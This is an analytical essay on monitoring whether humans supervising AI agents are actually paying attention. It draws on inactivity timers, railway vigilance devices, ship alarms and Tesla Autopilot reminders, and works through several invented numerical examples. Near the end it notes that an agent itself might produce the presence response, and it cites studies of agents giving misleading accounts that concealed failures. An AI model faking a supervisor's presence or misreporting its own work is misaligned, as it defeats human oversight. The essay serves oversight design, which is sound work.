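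A lack of disagreement is weak evidence of inattention when disagreement is rare anyway. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts. If a reviewer rejects 3% of prompts on average and each decision is independent, they will approve 50 in a row about 22% of the time without any change in attention. That probability falls below 5% only when the run reaches about 100. The same users reject 39% of plans, so by the same calculation seven straight approvals have a probability of only about 3%. Designers who use disagreement as a signal should therefore track it on plans or other large decisions, where a careful person often finds something to object to.

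*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining rejection rates and review times as evidence of real human oversight, but warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily desirable and that someone also has to review individual cases. A supervisor who knew that the program counted rejections could reject a harmless command now and then to keep the agent running.

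Even a genuine sign of attention may soon stop being reliable. In the silent-defect experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect, they fixed one of 11. The second group contained six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a supervisor who caught something ten minutes ago is still checking.

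Asking supervisors how well they are doing gives mixed results. When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when compared with the same person's other ratings. But those ratings had no consequences. If a low score paused the agent, people would have a reason to stop giving low scores.

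### A worked example

An invented example shows how these weaknesses combine. Suppose a design cuts an agent's permissions after ten minutes without input. Supervisors are attentive 70% of the time, absent 15% of the time and clicking from habit 15% of the time. The chance of ten minutes without input is 0.40 for an attentive supervisor, 0.98 for an absent one and 0.05 for one clicking from habit. The figure for an absent supervisor is below 1 because their computer may still register some input, for instance if a colleague bumps the mouse.

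In 1,000 such periods, the numbers would be:

| Supervisor's state | Periods | Silent | With input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 700 | 280 | 420 |
| Absent | 150 | 147 | 3 |
| Clicking from habit | 150 | 7.5 | 142.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 434.5 | 565.5 |

Only 154.5 of the 434.5 silent periods (about 36%) are real lapses. The other 280 would lead to false cuts, so the design would interrupt an attentive supervisor more often than it caught a lapse. It would also miss nearly half of the lapses, because only 154.5 of the 300 (about 52%) show up as silence.

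Almost all the missed lapses involve people clicking from habit. A shorter timer would not help much in these cases, because the clicks keep restarting it. It would also run out more often on attentive people who are still reading.

A second signal can help, but its effect depends on how the designer combines it with the first. Suppose the agent's page is out of view in 10% of the attentive supervisors' silent periods, 80% of the absent supervisors', and none of the habitual clickers'. Requiring both silence and a hidden page leaves 28 false cuts and 117.6 correct ones. About 81% of cuts then follow a real lapse, but the design catches only 39% of lapses.

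Suppose the program can also recognize approvals that come too fast for the difficulty of the decision. It finds them in 70% of the periods in which someone is clicking from habit and in 10% of the periods in which an attentive person is active. That adds 99.75 correct cuts and 42 false ones. The three periods in which the supervisor is absent but there is still input contain no approvals, so they add no cuts.

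| Rule for cutting permissions | Cuts per 1,000 periods | False cuts | Share of cuts that follow a lapse | Share of lapses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 435 | 280 | 36% | 52% |
| Silence with the page out of view | 146 | 28 | 81% | 39% |
| Silence, or hasty approvals | 576 | 322 | 44% | 85% |
| Silence with the page out of view, or hasty approvals | 287 | 70 | 76% | 72% |

The last rule does better than silence alone on both counts because each signal covers a different kind of lapse. The page signal separates readers from absent people, and the approval signal identifies people who are present but not reading. This advantage depends entirely on the invented 70%. Dissanayake and colleagues found differences in average review time, but they say their results do not establish reliable detection in real time.

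The result also depends on how common lapses are. If supervisors were attentive 95% of the time, with the remaining 5% split equally between absence and habit, only about 6% of silences would be lapses. A team this attentive would find that nearly all cuts were false, and would probably look for a way to turn the feature off.

### The objection to watching supervisors

Better signals require watching the supervisor more closely. Mitchell and colleagues, who favor measuring the quality of oversight, acknowledge that doing so is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. A supervisor who knows that quick approvals count against them can leave each prompt open for 20 seconds while reading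 the news.

The two problems make each other worse. Suppose an employer records review times to check that people are reading, and a manager later uses the records to identify slow reviewers. Careful reviewers would then have a reason to hurry. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research showing that even records kept for accountability can raise concerns about surveillance and lead workers to resist the records.

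People differ so much in how they type, review and look at the screen that a universal threshold is likely to be unfair. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest fitting a model to each person, but that requires a history of the person's behavior, so the fairer design may also be more intrusive.

A designer can reduce the intrusion by collecting less data. An inactivity rule needs only the time of the last input, so the software doesn't need to store which keys someone pressed. A camera-based rule could process the image on the supervisor's own computer and send only a yes or no. The objection is also weaker when people supervise their own agents and the data never leaves their machine. It is strongest for employees whose job is to watch an agent all day. Patterns of review time and disagreement would also be most informative about these employees, because they make enough decisions for a pattern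 to show.

### When inactivity is good enough

In the worked example, inactivity detected 147 of the 150 absences but almost none of the habitual clicking. It is therefore a decent signal of absence, and a designer can use it where absence is the main danger and an attentive supervisor would normally be doing something.

Short, sensitive steps fit this description. Someone helping an agent pay an invoice has to check the recipient, confirm the amount and perhaps enter a code, so a long silence is unusual. If an attentive supervisor's chance of being silent fell from 0.40 to 0.05, and nothing else in the example changed, about 82% of silences would be real lapses. A false cut would also do little harm, because the task takes only a few minutes and the supervisor is there to resume it. The design would still catch only 52% of lapses, so the payment itself needs some protection that works even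 when the supervisor clicks out of habit.

Many agents already work in short stretches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which took at most ten steps before a person intervened. But a few steps can take a long time if one is a slow calculation, so the designer needs to know how often an attentive person would act during a given task.

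Inactivity is the wrong signal for long runs that someone reviews afterwards. According to Anthropic, the vehicle company Nuro has agents work on research overnight and return finished code changes for review by morning. Nobody is expected to respond during such a run, so a ten-minute timer would stop the work soon after everyone went home. People supervise these runs at other times. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the task, and continue by verifying what it does. Shi and DiFranzo argue that people should focus their attention before consequential actions that are hard to reverse, since checking after a payment or message has gone out is too late. For an overnight run, that means deciding in advance which actions have to wait until morning.

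Inactivity is harder to interpret when an agent has several supervisors. If three people share responsibility for it, two can be away without any lapse in supervision. But if input from any of the three is enough to preserve the agent's permissions, one person's routine clicks can do so while each supervisor assumes that another is checking. A similar problem arises when one person watches several agents, since sending a message to one doesn't show that the person is monitoring the others. A designer would have to tie the signal to a particular agent and to the person currently responsible for it.

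Ordinary silence is also meaningless when people supervise by alert. They do other work until the system reports a problem, so their silence may mean only that there were no problems. The inactivity timer should therefore start when the system sends an alert. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the user doesn't answer then, the silence is much better evidence of absence, because an available user would have had a reason to respond.

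## Setting the timer and the warnings: train cabs, ship bridges and cars

A long silence while an agent is paying an invoice is decent evidence that the supervisor has gone, but a designer still has to decide how long to wait before acting on it and how much warning to give first. Railways, shipping companies and carmakers have made the same two decisions for their operators. Their intervals range from no delay to 12 minutes.

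### The held pedal

A steam locomotive nearly always carried a fireman, who could usually stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trams and underground trains put one person alone in the cab, so operators replaced the second person with a dead-man's control, a handle or pedal that cuts the power and applies the brakes as soon as the driver releases it. It has no timer or warning, so the train runs without an alert driver for about as short a time as possible, provided that only an alert driver can hold the control down.

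On 31 January 2003, a train carrying 47 passengers, a driver and a guard left Waterfall station, south of Sydney. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, the driver very probably became incapacitated soon afterwards, possibly because of a heart problem. The power lever was at its highest setting, and the train kept accelerating toward a bend with a speed limit of 60 km/h. It entered the bend at about 117 km/h, slightly above the 110 km/h at which it would overturn, rolled onto its side and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died.

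The train had two dead-man's controls, a twist grip on the power lever and a foot pedal, and the driver needed to hold only one of them. To use the pedal, the driver had to hold it in a middle position, since pressing too hard or too lightly would trigger the brakes. In principle, the brakes would therefore apply whether a driver slumped onto the pedal or slid off it. But this driver weighed about 118 kg, and the legs of a person over 110 kg could hold the pedal in the middle position by their weight alone.

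Investigators confirmed this by putting three police officers of the driver's build in a train simulator and asking them to act as if incapacitated. The pedal stayed in position without any effort from them, in one posture with only one foot on it. Some of the tests gave the same result in a real train. Measurements helped explain why. Setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, but it released only when the force dropped to between 39 and 54, so a resting leg could hold it with about half the force needed to set it.

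The State Rail Authority, which ran the train, had known about the problem for 14 years. An instructor reported in November 1988 that the weight of a driver's legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce this, and in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. More letters and risk assessments followed, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the pedal safer. Maintenance staff checked the pedal every 90 days by pressing it until a light came on. This showed that it could detect a foot, but didn't test whether it would detect a driver collapsing.

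The guard, in the rear cab, also had an emergency brake, but nobody had trained guards to recognize a speeding train. Drivers often exceeded the limit on that stretch, so high speed may not have seemed unusual. Some guards were also reluctant to challenge a driver. This guard was probably very tired, and realized that the train was out of control only when it failed to brake at the usual place, by which time it was too late. Nobody had switched on the train's two data recorders, so investigators had to reconstruct its speed from signal logs and simulations.

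Trains of this type had no vigilance device, although several others in the state did. One would probably have prevented the accident, but only narrowly. About 70 seconds passed between the driver's last likely action, applying full power, and the train overturning. The quickest vigilance devices restart their cycle with each control movement and shorten it as speed rises. They could complete the waiting time, the warning light and the buzzer in under 60 seconds, leaving about ten seconds for the brakes to bring the speed below the overturning point. A study for the official inquiry concluded that a device already in use on other trains would have slowed the train enough. But the NSW Ministry of Transport warned that on another stretch of track a train might reach a dangerous speed before even the shortest cycle ended, so a vigilance device can't completely replace a dead-man's control.

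The same division of labor would suit an agent. If the supervisor locks the screen or logs out, software can cut the agent's permissions at once, just as releasing the pedal cuts the power. The software then needs the timer only for lapses that it can't detect from such actions.

After the accident, Sydney's trains gained vigilance devices whose timers restart when the driver moves the controls, and medical checks for Australian rail workers came to include a heart assessment. McInerney's *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident Final Report* (2005), from a separate official inquiry, made 177 recommendations, counting sub-parts. The national rail regulator had verified 163 of them as complete by March 2020, according to ONRSR's *Waterfall SCOI Implementation Report 40* (2020). Automatic train protection was still unfinished and covered only part of the network, 17 years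 after the accident. It slows or stops a speeding train whatever the driver is doing, so it could have dealt with the immediate cause of the accident without any check on the driver's condition.

### Devices that demand a change

With the German Sifa (from *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, "safety driving circuit"), a train driver holds down a pedal or button for up to 30 seconds, then has to release it briefly and press again, which restarts the timer. The release is required because an incapacitated driver's leg could keep the pedal pressed. If the driver doesn't release it in time, a light comes on. If the driver doesn't respond to the light, a warning sounds for a few seconds, and then the train makes an emergency stop. Another version takes account of distance travelled as well as time.

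American locomotives have a device called an alerter, which mostly stays silent while the driver is busy. The federal rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, lists six control movements that can restart its timer, including moving the throttle, using the brakes, and sounding the horn or bell. At least three of them must work at any given time. The definition of an alerter in OMB.report's *49 Cfr 229* requires a change in a control, so leaving the throttle in one position doesn't count. A driver who makes none of these movements has to press a reset button. When the timer runs out, an alarm sounds. On newer locomotives, a light comes on at least five seconds before the alarm. If the driver still doesn't respond, the brakes stop the train.

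An agent's timer could restart in the same way whenever the supervisor opens a changed file, edits a draft or answers a question from the agent. Only supervisors who did none of these things would get a prompt asking whether they were there. The designer would have to choose carefully which actions restart the timer, because routine ones may not show that the supervisor is paying attention. Train drivers routinely sound the horn at level crossings, for example, and that can restart the alerter just as braking for a hazard does.

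The American rule also adjusts the timer to the speed of the train. The interval in seconds must be within ten seconds of 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour, which gives 40 seconds at 60 mph and 80 seconds at 30 mph. Below 20 mph, it is about two minutes. A train moving at *v* miles per hour for 2,400/*v* seconds covers 2,400/3,600 of a mile, or two-thirds of a mile, whatever *v* is. In effect, the formula limits how far a train may travel without any sign of activity from its driver. The ten-second tolerance makes this limit approximate. At 60 mph, a train covers between half a mile and about 0.83 miles in the permitted interval of 30 to 50 seconds.

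American passenger railroads set their own timing, but under the rule reproduced by CustomsMobile they must consider the train's maximum speed and the signal system's capabilities, and document why they chose that timing. The Australasian rail industry's code of practice, RISSB's *Vigilance Systems and Timing Cycles* (2025), also gives operators a process for choosing a cycle that suits their conditions, and warns that a badly designed cycle can make drivers perform worse. Builders of agents could usefully document their reasons too, because an interval such as ten minutes is arbitrary without them.

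### Answering while drowsy or asleep

Drivers can answer a timed prompt while paying very little attention to the train. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66, at Jumperkine, Western Australia* (2024) describes a driver working alone on the night of 24 December 2019 who had passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours. The locomotive's vigilance device showed a light after 40 seconds without input and sounded an alarm ten seconds later. If the driver still did not respond, it would apply the emergency brake.

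The device worked as designed. The driver kept pressing the button while passing a yellow signal, a sign warning of a speed restriction, and then a red signal at 72 km/h. The driver applied the emergency brake only when the headlights lit up a stationary train, and died in the collision. The ATSB found strong signs that fatigue had impaired the driver, who was almost certainly unaware of having passed a red signal.

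Going by the recorded times, one press of the button could have delayed the emergency brake until it was too late to prevent a collision. The driver last pressed the button at 1:59:05, three seconds before the red signal probably came into view and 19 seconds before the train passed it. If the driver had lost consciousness right after that press, the emergency brake would have come on about a minute later, at around 2:00:05. At a steady 72 km/h, the train would have reached the one in front at about 2:00:04.

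Four months earlier, another driver for the same company had passed a red signal at Beckwith at 104 km/h and stopped about 900 meters from a stationary train. The company's investigation, which the ATSB summarizes, concluded that the driver had responded to the vigilance device at least eight times while asleep, when both its light and its sound were active. Some of these responses were throttle movements, so even an ordinary control movement doesn't prove that a driver is awake. At Wagga Wagga in the same year, a train with a crew of two passed three red signals while its recorder showed the driver responding to the device. Neither crew member could remember the last part of the journey, and investigators never established why they had missed the signals.

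East Germany's railways had a similar problem, with serious accidents in which drivers fell asleep but the pedal somehow kept moving. The railways introduced a type of Sifa that lit a signal at random times and distances, and the driver had to press a button to acknowledge it.

All of this evidence comes from accidents and near misses, so it can't show how often drivers answer by reflex, because nobody investigates the nights when the buzzer wakes the driver. Investigators also had to infer how alert the drivers were from recorders, sleep histories and, at Beckwith, the driver's own account, since nobody measured it at the time. An experiment that compared drivers' answers with measurements of their sleepiness would be much stronger evidence. The nearest thing the ATSB cites is a 1974 study by Hildebrandt and colleagues, which linked fatigue in railway work to slower reactions to safety alarms.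 But the cases do show that a driver can answer by reflex repeatedly within a single lapse, and RISSB lists reflex answers as a limitation of vigilance devices in general.

The Jumperkine recorder showed that the driver took longer and longer to answer in the 35 minutes before the red signal, and in the last few minutes mostly answered only after the alarm had sounded. The device didn't use these delays, and any answer before the brake came on restarted the full 40 seconds. An agent's software could record the delay and shorten the next interval when answers slow down. Delay is a clearer sign of inattention when a prompt only checks whether the supervisor is there than when it requests approval, because a slow answer to an approval request might mean that the supervisor is reading carefully.

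### Calling another officer

A ship can't safely stop in a shipping lane every time an officer fails to press a button. The 2002 standard for bridge alarms from the International Maritime Organization (the UN agency for shipping), MSC.128(75), therefore has the alarm call other people while the ship holds its course and speed. The time allowed between resets can be set from 3 to 12 minutes. When it runs out, a light comes on. If nobody resets the alarm within 15 seconds, it sounds on the bridge, and after another 15 seconds it sounds where the captain or a backup officer is. Ninety seconds later, it calls further crew members who could help. Larger ships can extend this last delay to three minutes to give the backup officer time to reach the bridge.

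At 15 knots, a ship covers three nautical miles in 12 minutes, which matters far more in a busy strait than in open ocean. The standard also lets officers reset the alarm only from places on the bridge that give a proper lookout, and holding the button down doesn't extend the interval. Similarly, an agent's reset button could sit beside the record of its latest actions, so that the supervisor at least has to bring that record up on the screen to press it.

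Calling a second person takes time, as the Jumperkine collision also shows. When the train passed the red signal, an alarm went off in the network's control center, but the controller took 42 seconds to call the driver, five seconds before the impact. The ATSB looked at 18 similar events on two freight networks and found a median response time of 91 seconds. Controllers had some reason to hesitate, because maintenance work and equipment faults could set off the same alarm. In four other investigated incidents where controllers made an emergency call, they responded in 6 to 17 seconds.

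If an agent taking 12 actions a minute kept working while a second supervisor took 91 seconds to respond, it would complete about 18 more actions. Cutting permissions before calling someone is usually safer. The ship's approach of calling someone first makes more sense when stopping would itself do harm, which depends on where the task can safely be paused.

### Seconds, not minutes: cars

UN Regulation 171 covers cars that steer and control their own speed while the driver supervises. When the driver looks away from the road for about five seconds, the car has to alert them. At 110 km/h, it travels about 150 meters in that time. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to escalate the warnings with sound or vibration and eventually bring itself to a controlled stop. If the car requires hands on the wheel, it also has to warn drivers who let go.

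Timers that check only whether the driver's hands are on the wheel have often been longer. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, has sounded a loud alarm after 30 seconds of hands-free driving. After about a minute, it has turned on the hazard lights and stopped the car.

Drivers can tolerate a five-second timer because a camera checks their eyes, so they don't have to do anything extra while watching the road. Having to press a button every five seconds would be intolerable. Similarly, a supervisor doesn't have to do anything extra if the agent's software checks whether its page is in view. A designer can set a very short timer for a signal that an attentive supervisor produces without effort, but needs a longer one for a signal that requires an answer. A short timer doesn't make the signal a more reliable sign of attention, though, since a driver can look straight at an obstacle and still hit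 it.

| Device | What restarts the timer | Interval | Warnings | Final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held pedal or handle | No timer; the driver keeps pressing | None | None | Emergency brake at once |
| German Sifa | Brief release of the pedal or button | 30 seconds | Light, then sound for a few seconds | Emergency stop |
| Vigilance device at Jumperkine | Control movement or button | 40 seconds | Light, then sound 10 seconds later | Emergency brake |
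| American alerter | Control movement or reset button | 2,400 ÷ speed in mph (40 seconds at 60 mph) | Sound; on newer locomotives, a light at least 5 seconds earlier | Brakes stop the train |
| Ship bridge alarm | Reset on the bridge | 3 to 12 minutes | Light, then sound on the bridge 15 seconds later | Calls a backup officer or the captain, then other crew |
| Car under UN Regulation 171 | Eyes back on the road | About 5 seconds | Request to look at the road, then stronger warnings | Controlled stop |

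### Working out the exposure for an agent

For an agent, unattended exposure is the length of the timer, plus the warning, plus the time it takes to cut permissions. Multiplying by the agent's speed gives the number of actions that pass in the meantime:

actions = actions per minute × (timer + warning + time to cut)

Suppose an agent takes 12 actions a minute. With a ten-minute timer, a one-minute warning and five seconds to cut permissions, about 133 actions pass before the agent stops. A two-minute timer and a 30-second warning reduce this to about 31.

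This is the worst case, in which the supervisor leaves immediately after restarting the timer. If the lapse is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, half of the timer has already run on average. The table shows both figures and the number of prompts a supervisor who gives no other input would get in an eight-hour day. The last row uses an interval like a train's.

| Timer | Warning | Actions in the worst case | Actions on average | Prompts in eight hours |
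|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 133 | 73 | 48 |
| 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 31 | 19 | 240 |
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 9 | 6 | 960 |

Halving the timer doubles the number of prompts. A prompt every two minutes would add up to 50 in an hour and 40 minutes, and Anthropic's testers were catching very few dangerous commands by their 50th approval request. A supervisor who reads, edits and replies to the agent would see fewer prompts if those actions restarted the timer.

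The formula also assumes that supervisors who stop checking will stop answering prompts, but the driver at Beckwith kept answering while asleep. Suppose that supervisors in a lapse still answer each prompt by reflex with a probability of four in five, independently each time. On average, they will answer four prompts before missing one, so a two-minute timer runs for ten minutes in total. Including the time for the final warning and the cut, the agent takes about 127 actions. That is nearly as many as a ten-minute timer allows when the supervisor has left the room.

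At the same rate of reflex answers, the ten-minute timer would let through about 613 actions, far more than the two-minute timer, so a shorter timer still helps. But the shorter timer also gives people five times as much practice at answering without thinking. If that practice raised the share of reflex answers from 80% to 96%, the two-minute timer would lose its whole advantage. Both percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for people supervising agents.

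Shortening the timer also doesn't reduce the number of actions the agent takes during the warning. The agent takes 13 actions during the warning and the cut in the first design, and seven in the second. A train has to keep moving during the warning because stopping it is expensive, but an agent can hold back a payment for 30 seconds while it waits for an answer. If the agent holds all its actions as soon as the warning begins, the warning adds almost nothing to the exposure, and the designer can make it long enough for the supervisor to walk back from the kitchen.

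### Counting actions instead of minutes

A timer set in minutes has to suit the agent's speed, and a new version of an agent can be much faster than the last. At 120 actions a minute, the agent could take 310 actions under the two-minute design instead of 31. The American alerter rule avoids this problem by keeping the distance a train travels before the timer runs out roughly constant. The equivalent for an agent would be a limit on the number of actions it may take after the supervisor's last input.

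With a limit of 20 actions, a 30-second warning and a five-second cut, the agent in the example would complete at most 27 actions. At ten times the speed it would complete up to 90, mostly because of the warning. If it paused during the warning, it would stop at roughly 20 actions at either speed.

But a simple count would produce too many prompts. At 12 actions a minute, an agent would reach its limit every 100 seconds, or 288 times in eight hours. At ten times that speed, it would prompt the supervisor every ten seconds. The count would be bearable only if harmless actions used up less of the limit than harmful ones.

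Suppose that reading a file uses no points, editing a draft uses one, changing a record that can be restored uses four, and sending an email uses the whole allowance of 20. An agent could then read for hours without triggering a prompt. If nine out of ten actions were reads and the rest used one point each, the original agent would reach the limit about every 17 minutes. That is 29 prompts in a day, fewer than with the ten-minute timer. The prompts would also tend to come when there was something worth checking.

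It is hard to estimate how much harm each action could do. Two of Operator's more serious errors were bulk removals of email labels, though removing a label seems trivial. An error can also become irreversible with time. A user can correct a medication reminder with the wrong date only until the day the patient needs it. One command can delete 10,000 records, so the software has to count the records affected as well as the commands. An agent may also do harm just by reading, for example when it opens private messages.

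The setting matters as much as the action. In another report, the ATSB cautioned that vigilance devices may be less effective on a city railway, where trains run close together and drivers have more to do. Similarly, 20 edits to a payroll database are more worrying than 20 edits in a folder of test files, so a sensible limit would be lower for the payroll work. If the designer can't tell how dangerous an action is, the safer choice is to count it as using the full allowance.

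An action limit also needs a time limit. A supervisor might go home while an agent is running a slow calculation, and the agent would still have most of its allowance left when it finished the next morning. The German Sifa that counts both time and distance is a good model. The agent would need a response from its supervisor after 20 points or, say, 30 minutes of work that can change something, whichever came first.

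### Where the comparison breaks down

A vigilance device makes train drivers do what they have already agreed to do, which is stay in the cab and watch the line, but someone who hands a task to an agent in order to do something else hasn't agreed to keep watching. Railway intervals are therefore poor defaults for most office work, even though they would keep exposure low.

Distance is also a better measure of danger for a train than the number of actions is for an agent. Each extra meter brings the train closer to whatever is on the track. An agent may take 500 harmless actions and then do all its damage in one. It then makes little difference whether the timer allowed 31 actions or 133, because the dangerous action might be the third. A timer makes such an action less likely to happen while the supervisor isn't paying attention, but can't rule it out, so irreversible actions need separate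 approval even if the supervisor has just responded.

Agents are easier to stop than vehicles. The freight train at Jumperkine would have needed about 516 meters to stop from 72 km/h, and a ship needs much longer. Software can block an agent's next action in a fraction of a second, though it can't recall a message that has already gone out. It can also set a short time limit for sending and deleting and a long one for drafting, while a train's emergency brake stops the whole train.

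## Guarding against habitual clicks and faked presence

A timer restarts whenever a response arrives, so its length hardly matters if the response doesn't come from someone who is supervising. A supervisor may click from habit, or may set up an object or a script to respond so they can be elsewhere. The agent itself may also produce the response, perhaps while doing exactly what its user asked.

Habitual clicks and faked presence need different remedies. A question about the agent's next action may catch a supervisor who is clicking from habit, but a program that can read the screen could answer it. Putting the button on a phone that the agent can't reach prevents the agent from pressing it, but the supervisor could still press it without reading what's on the screen.

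### Steering-wheel sensors and the Tesla recall

Much of the evidence on people who respond to attention checks without looking, or have something else respond for them, comes from partly automated cars. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed, but the driver has to watch the road. Earlier versions judged the driver's attention by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. This is a weak sign of attention because a driver can nudge the wheel while reading a phone.

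The sensor can also miss a driver whose hand is on the wheel. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied videos of drivers receiving Autopilot's reminders to turn the wheel slightly. In 52% of the reminders that ended at the first stage, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began, but presumably wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

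Some drivers wanted to get rid of the reminders completely. In June 2018, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sent a cease-and-desist letter to the maker of a "nag reduction device" for Teslas. According to NHTSA (2018), the device's main function was to disable the feature that checked for hands on the wheel and warned the driver. The letter applied only to that seller and did not fix the weakness in the sensor.

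NHTSA's later investigation of the cars themselves, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators excluded 489 for reasons such as too little data, Autopilot not being in use or the other vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard. In the other 256, the car left the road on a slippery surface or after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, so these crashes are weaker evidence about attention.

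NHTSA concluded that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system" was poorly suited to automation that could do so much, and that foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. The counts are not enough to determine how many of these crashes a better check on the driver would have prevented.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars for a software update that enlarged the warning text and tightened monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on. The update also introduced a one-week Autopilot suspension for drivers whose inattention had forced the system to disengage three or five times, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera. By January 2026, nearly 99% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

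On the day NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Without knowing how far those cars had driven, nobody can tell from that number whether the update reduced crashes. In a more informative test at the agency's research center, testers found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began if the cabin camera had no clear view.

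### Cameras and the IIHS ratings

A camera that tracks the driver's face or eyes measures something closer to attention than a force sensor does. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, has pushed carmakers to monitor both gaze and hand position by requiring both for a good rating. The two are harder to fake together than separately.

IIHS tested 14 systems and rated none good, one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). The two Tesla systems, both rated poor, were running software from before the recall.

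The systems were better at warning inattentive drivers than at detecting inattention. Four of the 14 systems scored "good" for attention reminders, but none did for driver monitoring, and eight scored "poor." General Motors' Super Cruise was the only system to meet every requirement for emergency procedures, and it also had good reminders, but its driver monitoring was poor, and reminders can't help if the system doesn't detect that the driver has stopped paying attention.

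IIHS also checks what happens when the camera can't see the driver's face, and expects the system to give a warning or refuse to start. An agent's software should likewise treat a lost signal as a lack of evidence that the supervisor is paying attention. But because eye trackers fail to detect some people's eyes, the software should offer those people another way to respond before it cuts the agent's permissions.

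The ratings measure whether the safeguards meet IIHS's criteria, not whether drivers of higher-rated cars pay more attention or crash less often. Drivers may also change their behavior once they know how a safeguard works.

### What drivers learned from the reminders

Mueller and colleagues gave 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation, 12 of them men, and recorded them for a month. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders. Reminders usually began with a silent message and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the car added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. A small movement of the wheel was enough to stop the sequence because the sensor couldn't detect where the driver was looking.

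About 98% of the reminders ended at the silent stage. Of the 72 that escalated, 16 ended in a lockout, and 12 of those involved the same driver. The weekly rates below are estimates that account for differences between drivers.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
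| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first and fourth weeks, escalations fell by 64% while first-stage reminders rose by 26%. The fall could mean the drivers had learned to pay attention, or at least to return their attention to the road before a lapse grew long. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Alexandra Mueller called escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but said better safeguards were needed to turn that change into more attentive driving.

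The drivers may instead have learned the timing. IIHS's president, David Harkey, warned in the same article against training people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

The videos support Harkey's reading. Drivers had learned to answer first-stage reminders but were paying less attention to the road around the time the reminders appeared. In those periods, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and doing things unrelated to driving each rose by nine points. By the fourth week, drivers were also taking their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

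It is less certain that the reminders caused this, because there was no comparison group driving without them and people may relax as they get used to automation. IIHS also reports a month-long study of 29 drivers of a Volvo with partial automation. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, which drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had recruited that group differently and couldn't say whether the software explained the difference.

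The Tesla study was also small and covered only the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one. In about a third of the first-stage cases, the footage didn't show clearly where the driver was looking. The study didn't measure the effect on crashes either. Long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could conceivably make driving safer. But if the short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use.

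A company using similar prompts for an agent could easily misread its own records, which would show quick answers and fewer warnings reaching the final stage even if supervisors were checking less of the agent's work. To detect this, it would need a measure that doesn't restart the timer, such as how often supervisors, after answering a prompt, open the files the agent has changed.

Mueller and colleagues suggest investigating whether a car could take into account how often a driver has triggered reminders, how far these escalated and what the driver did afterwards. Similarly, an agent could shorten the interval between prompts or ask a harder question if its supervisor repeatedly answers a prompt and immediately returns to another window.

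### Asking about the action at hand

A supervisor can click "Continue" from habit because the same click works whatever the agent is about to do. The software could instead ask a question whose answer depends on the action. Suppose an agent is about to send a payment reminder to 340 customers, although only 34 of them owe money. The software could ask the supervisor to open the list of recipients and type in how many people will receive the email, which they can't do without at least looking. If the software instead offered four numbers to choose from, a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

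The software should work out the correct answer from the email itself, not from the agent's description of it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that concealed failures.

Such a question is one example of the "strategic points of friction" that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They rely on psychologists' distinction between fast, habitual thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine approvals encourage the fast kind, and people don't easily switch to the slow kind in the middle of a task, so the interface has to help them. This argument from psychology is plausible, but it is not a test of such questions on people who supervise agents.

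Also, a correct answer shows only that the supervisor has found the number. They might type "340" without realizing that 306 of those recipients shouldn't get the email. Asking how many of the recipients have unpaid invoices would be more likely to expose the mistake. But if the software had the data to check the answer, it could stop the email without asking anyone.

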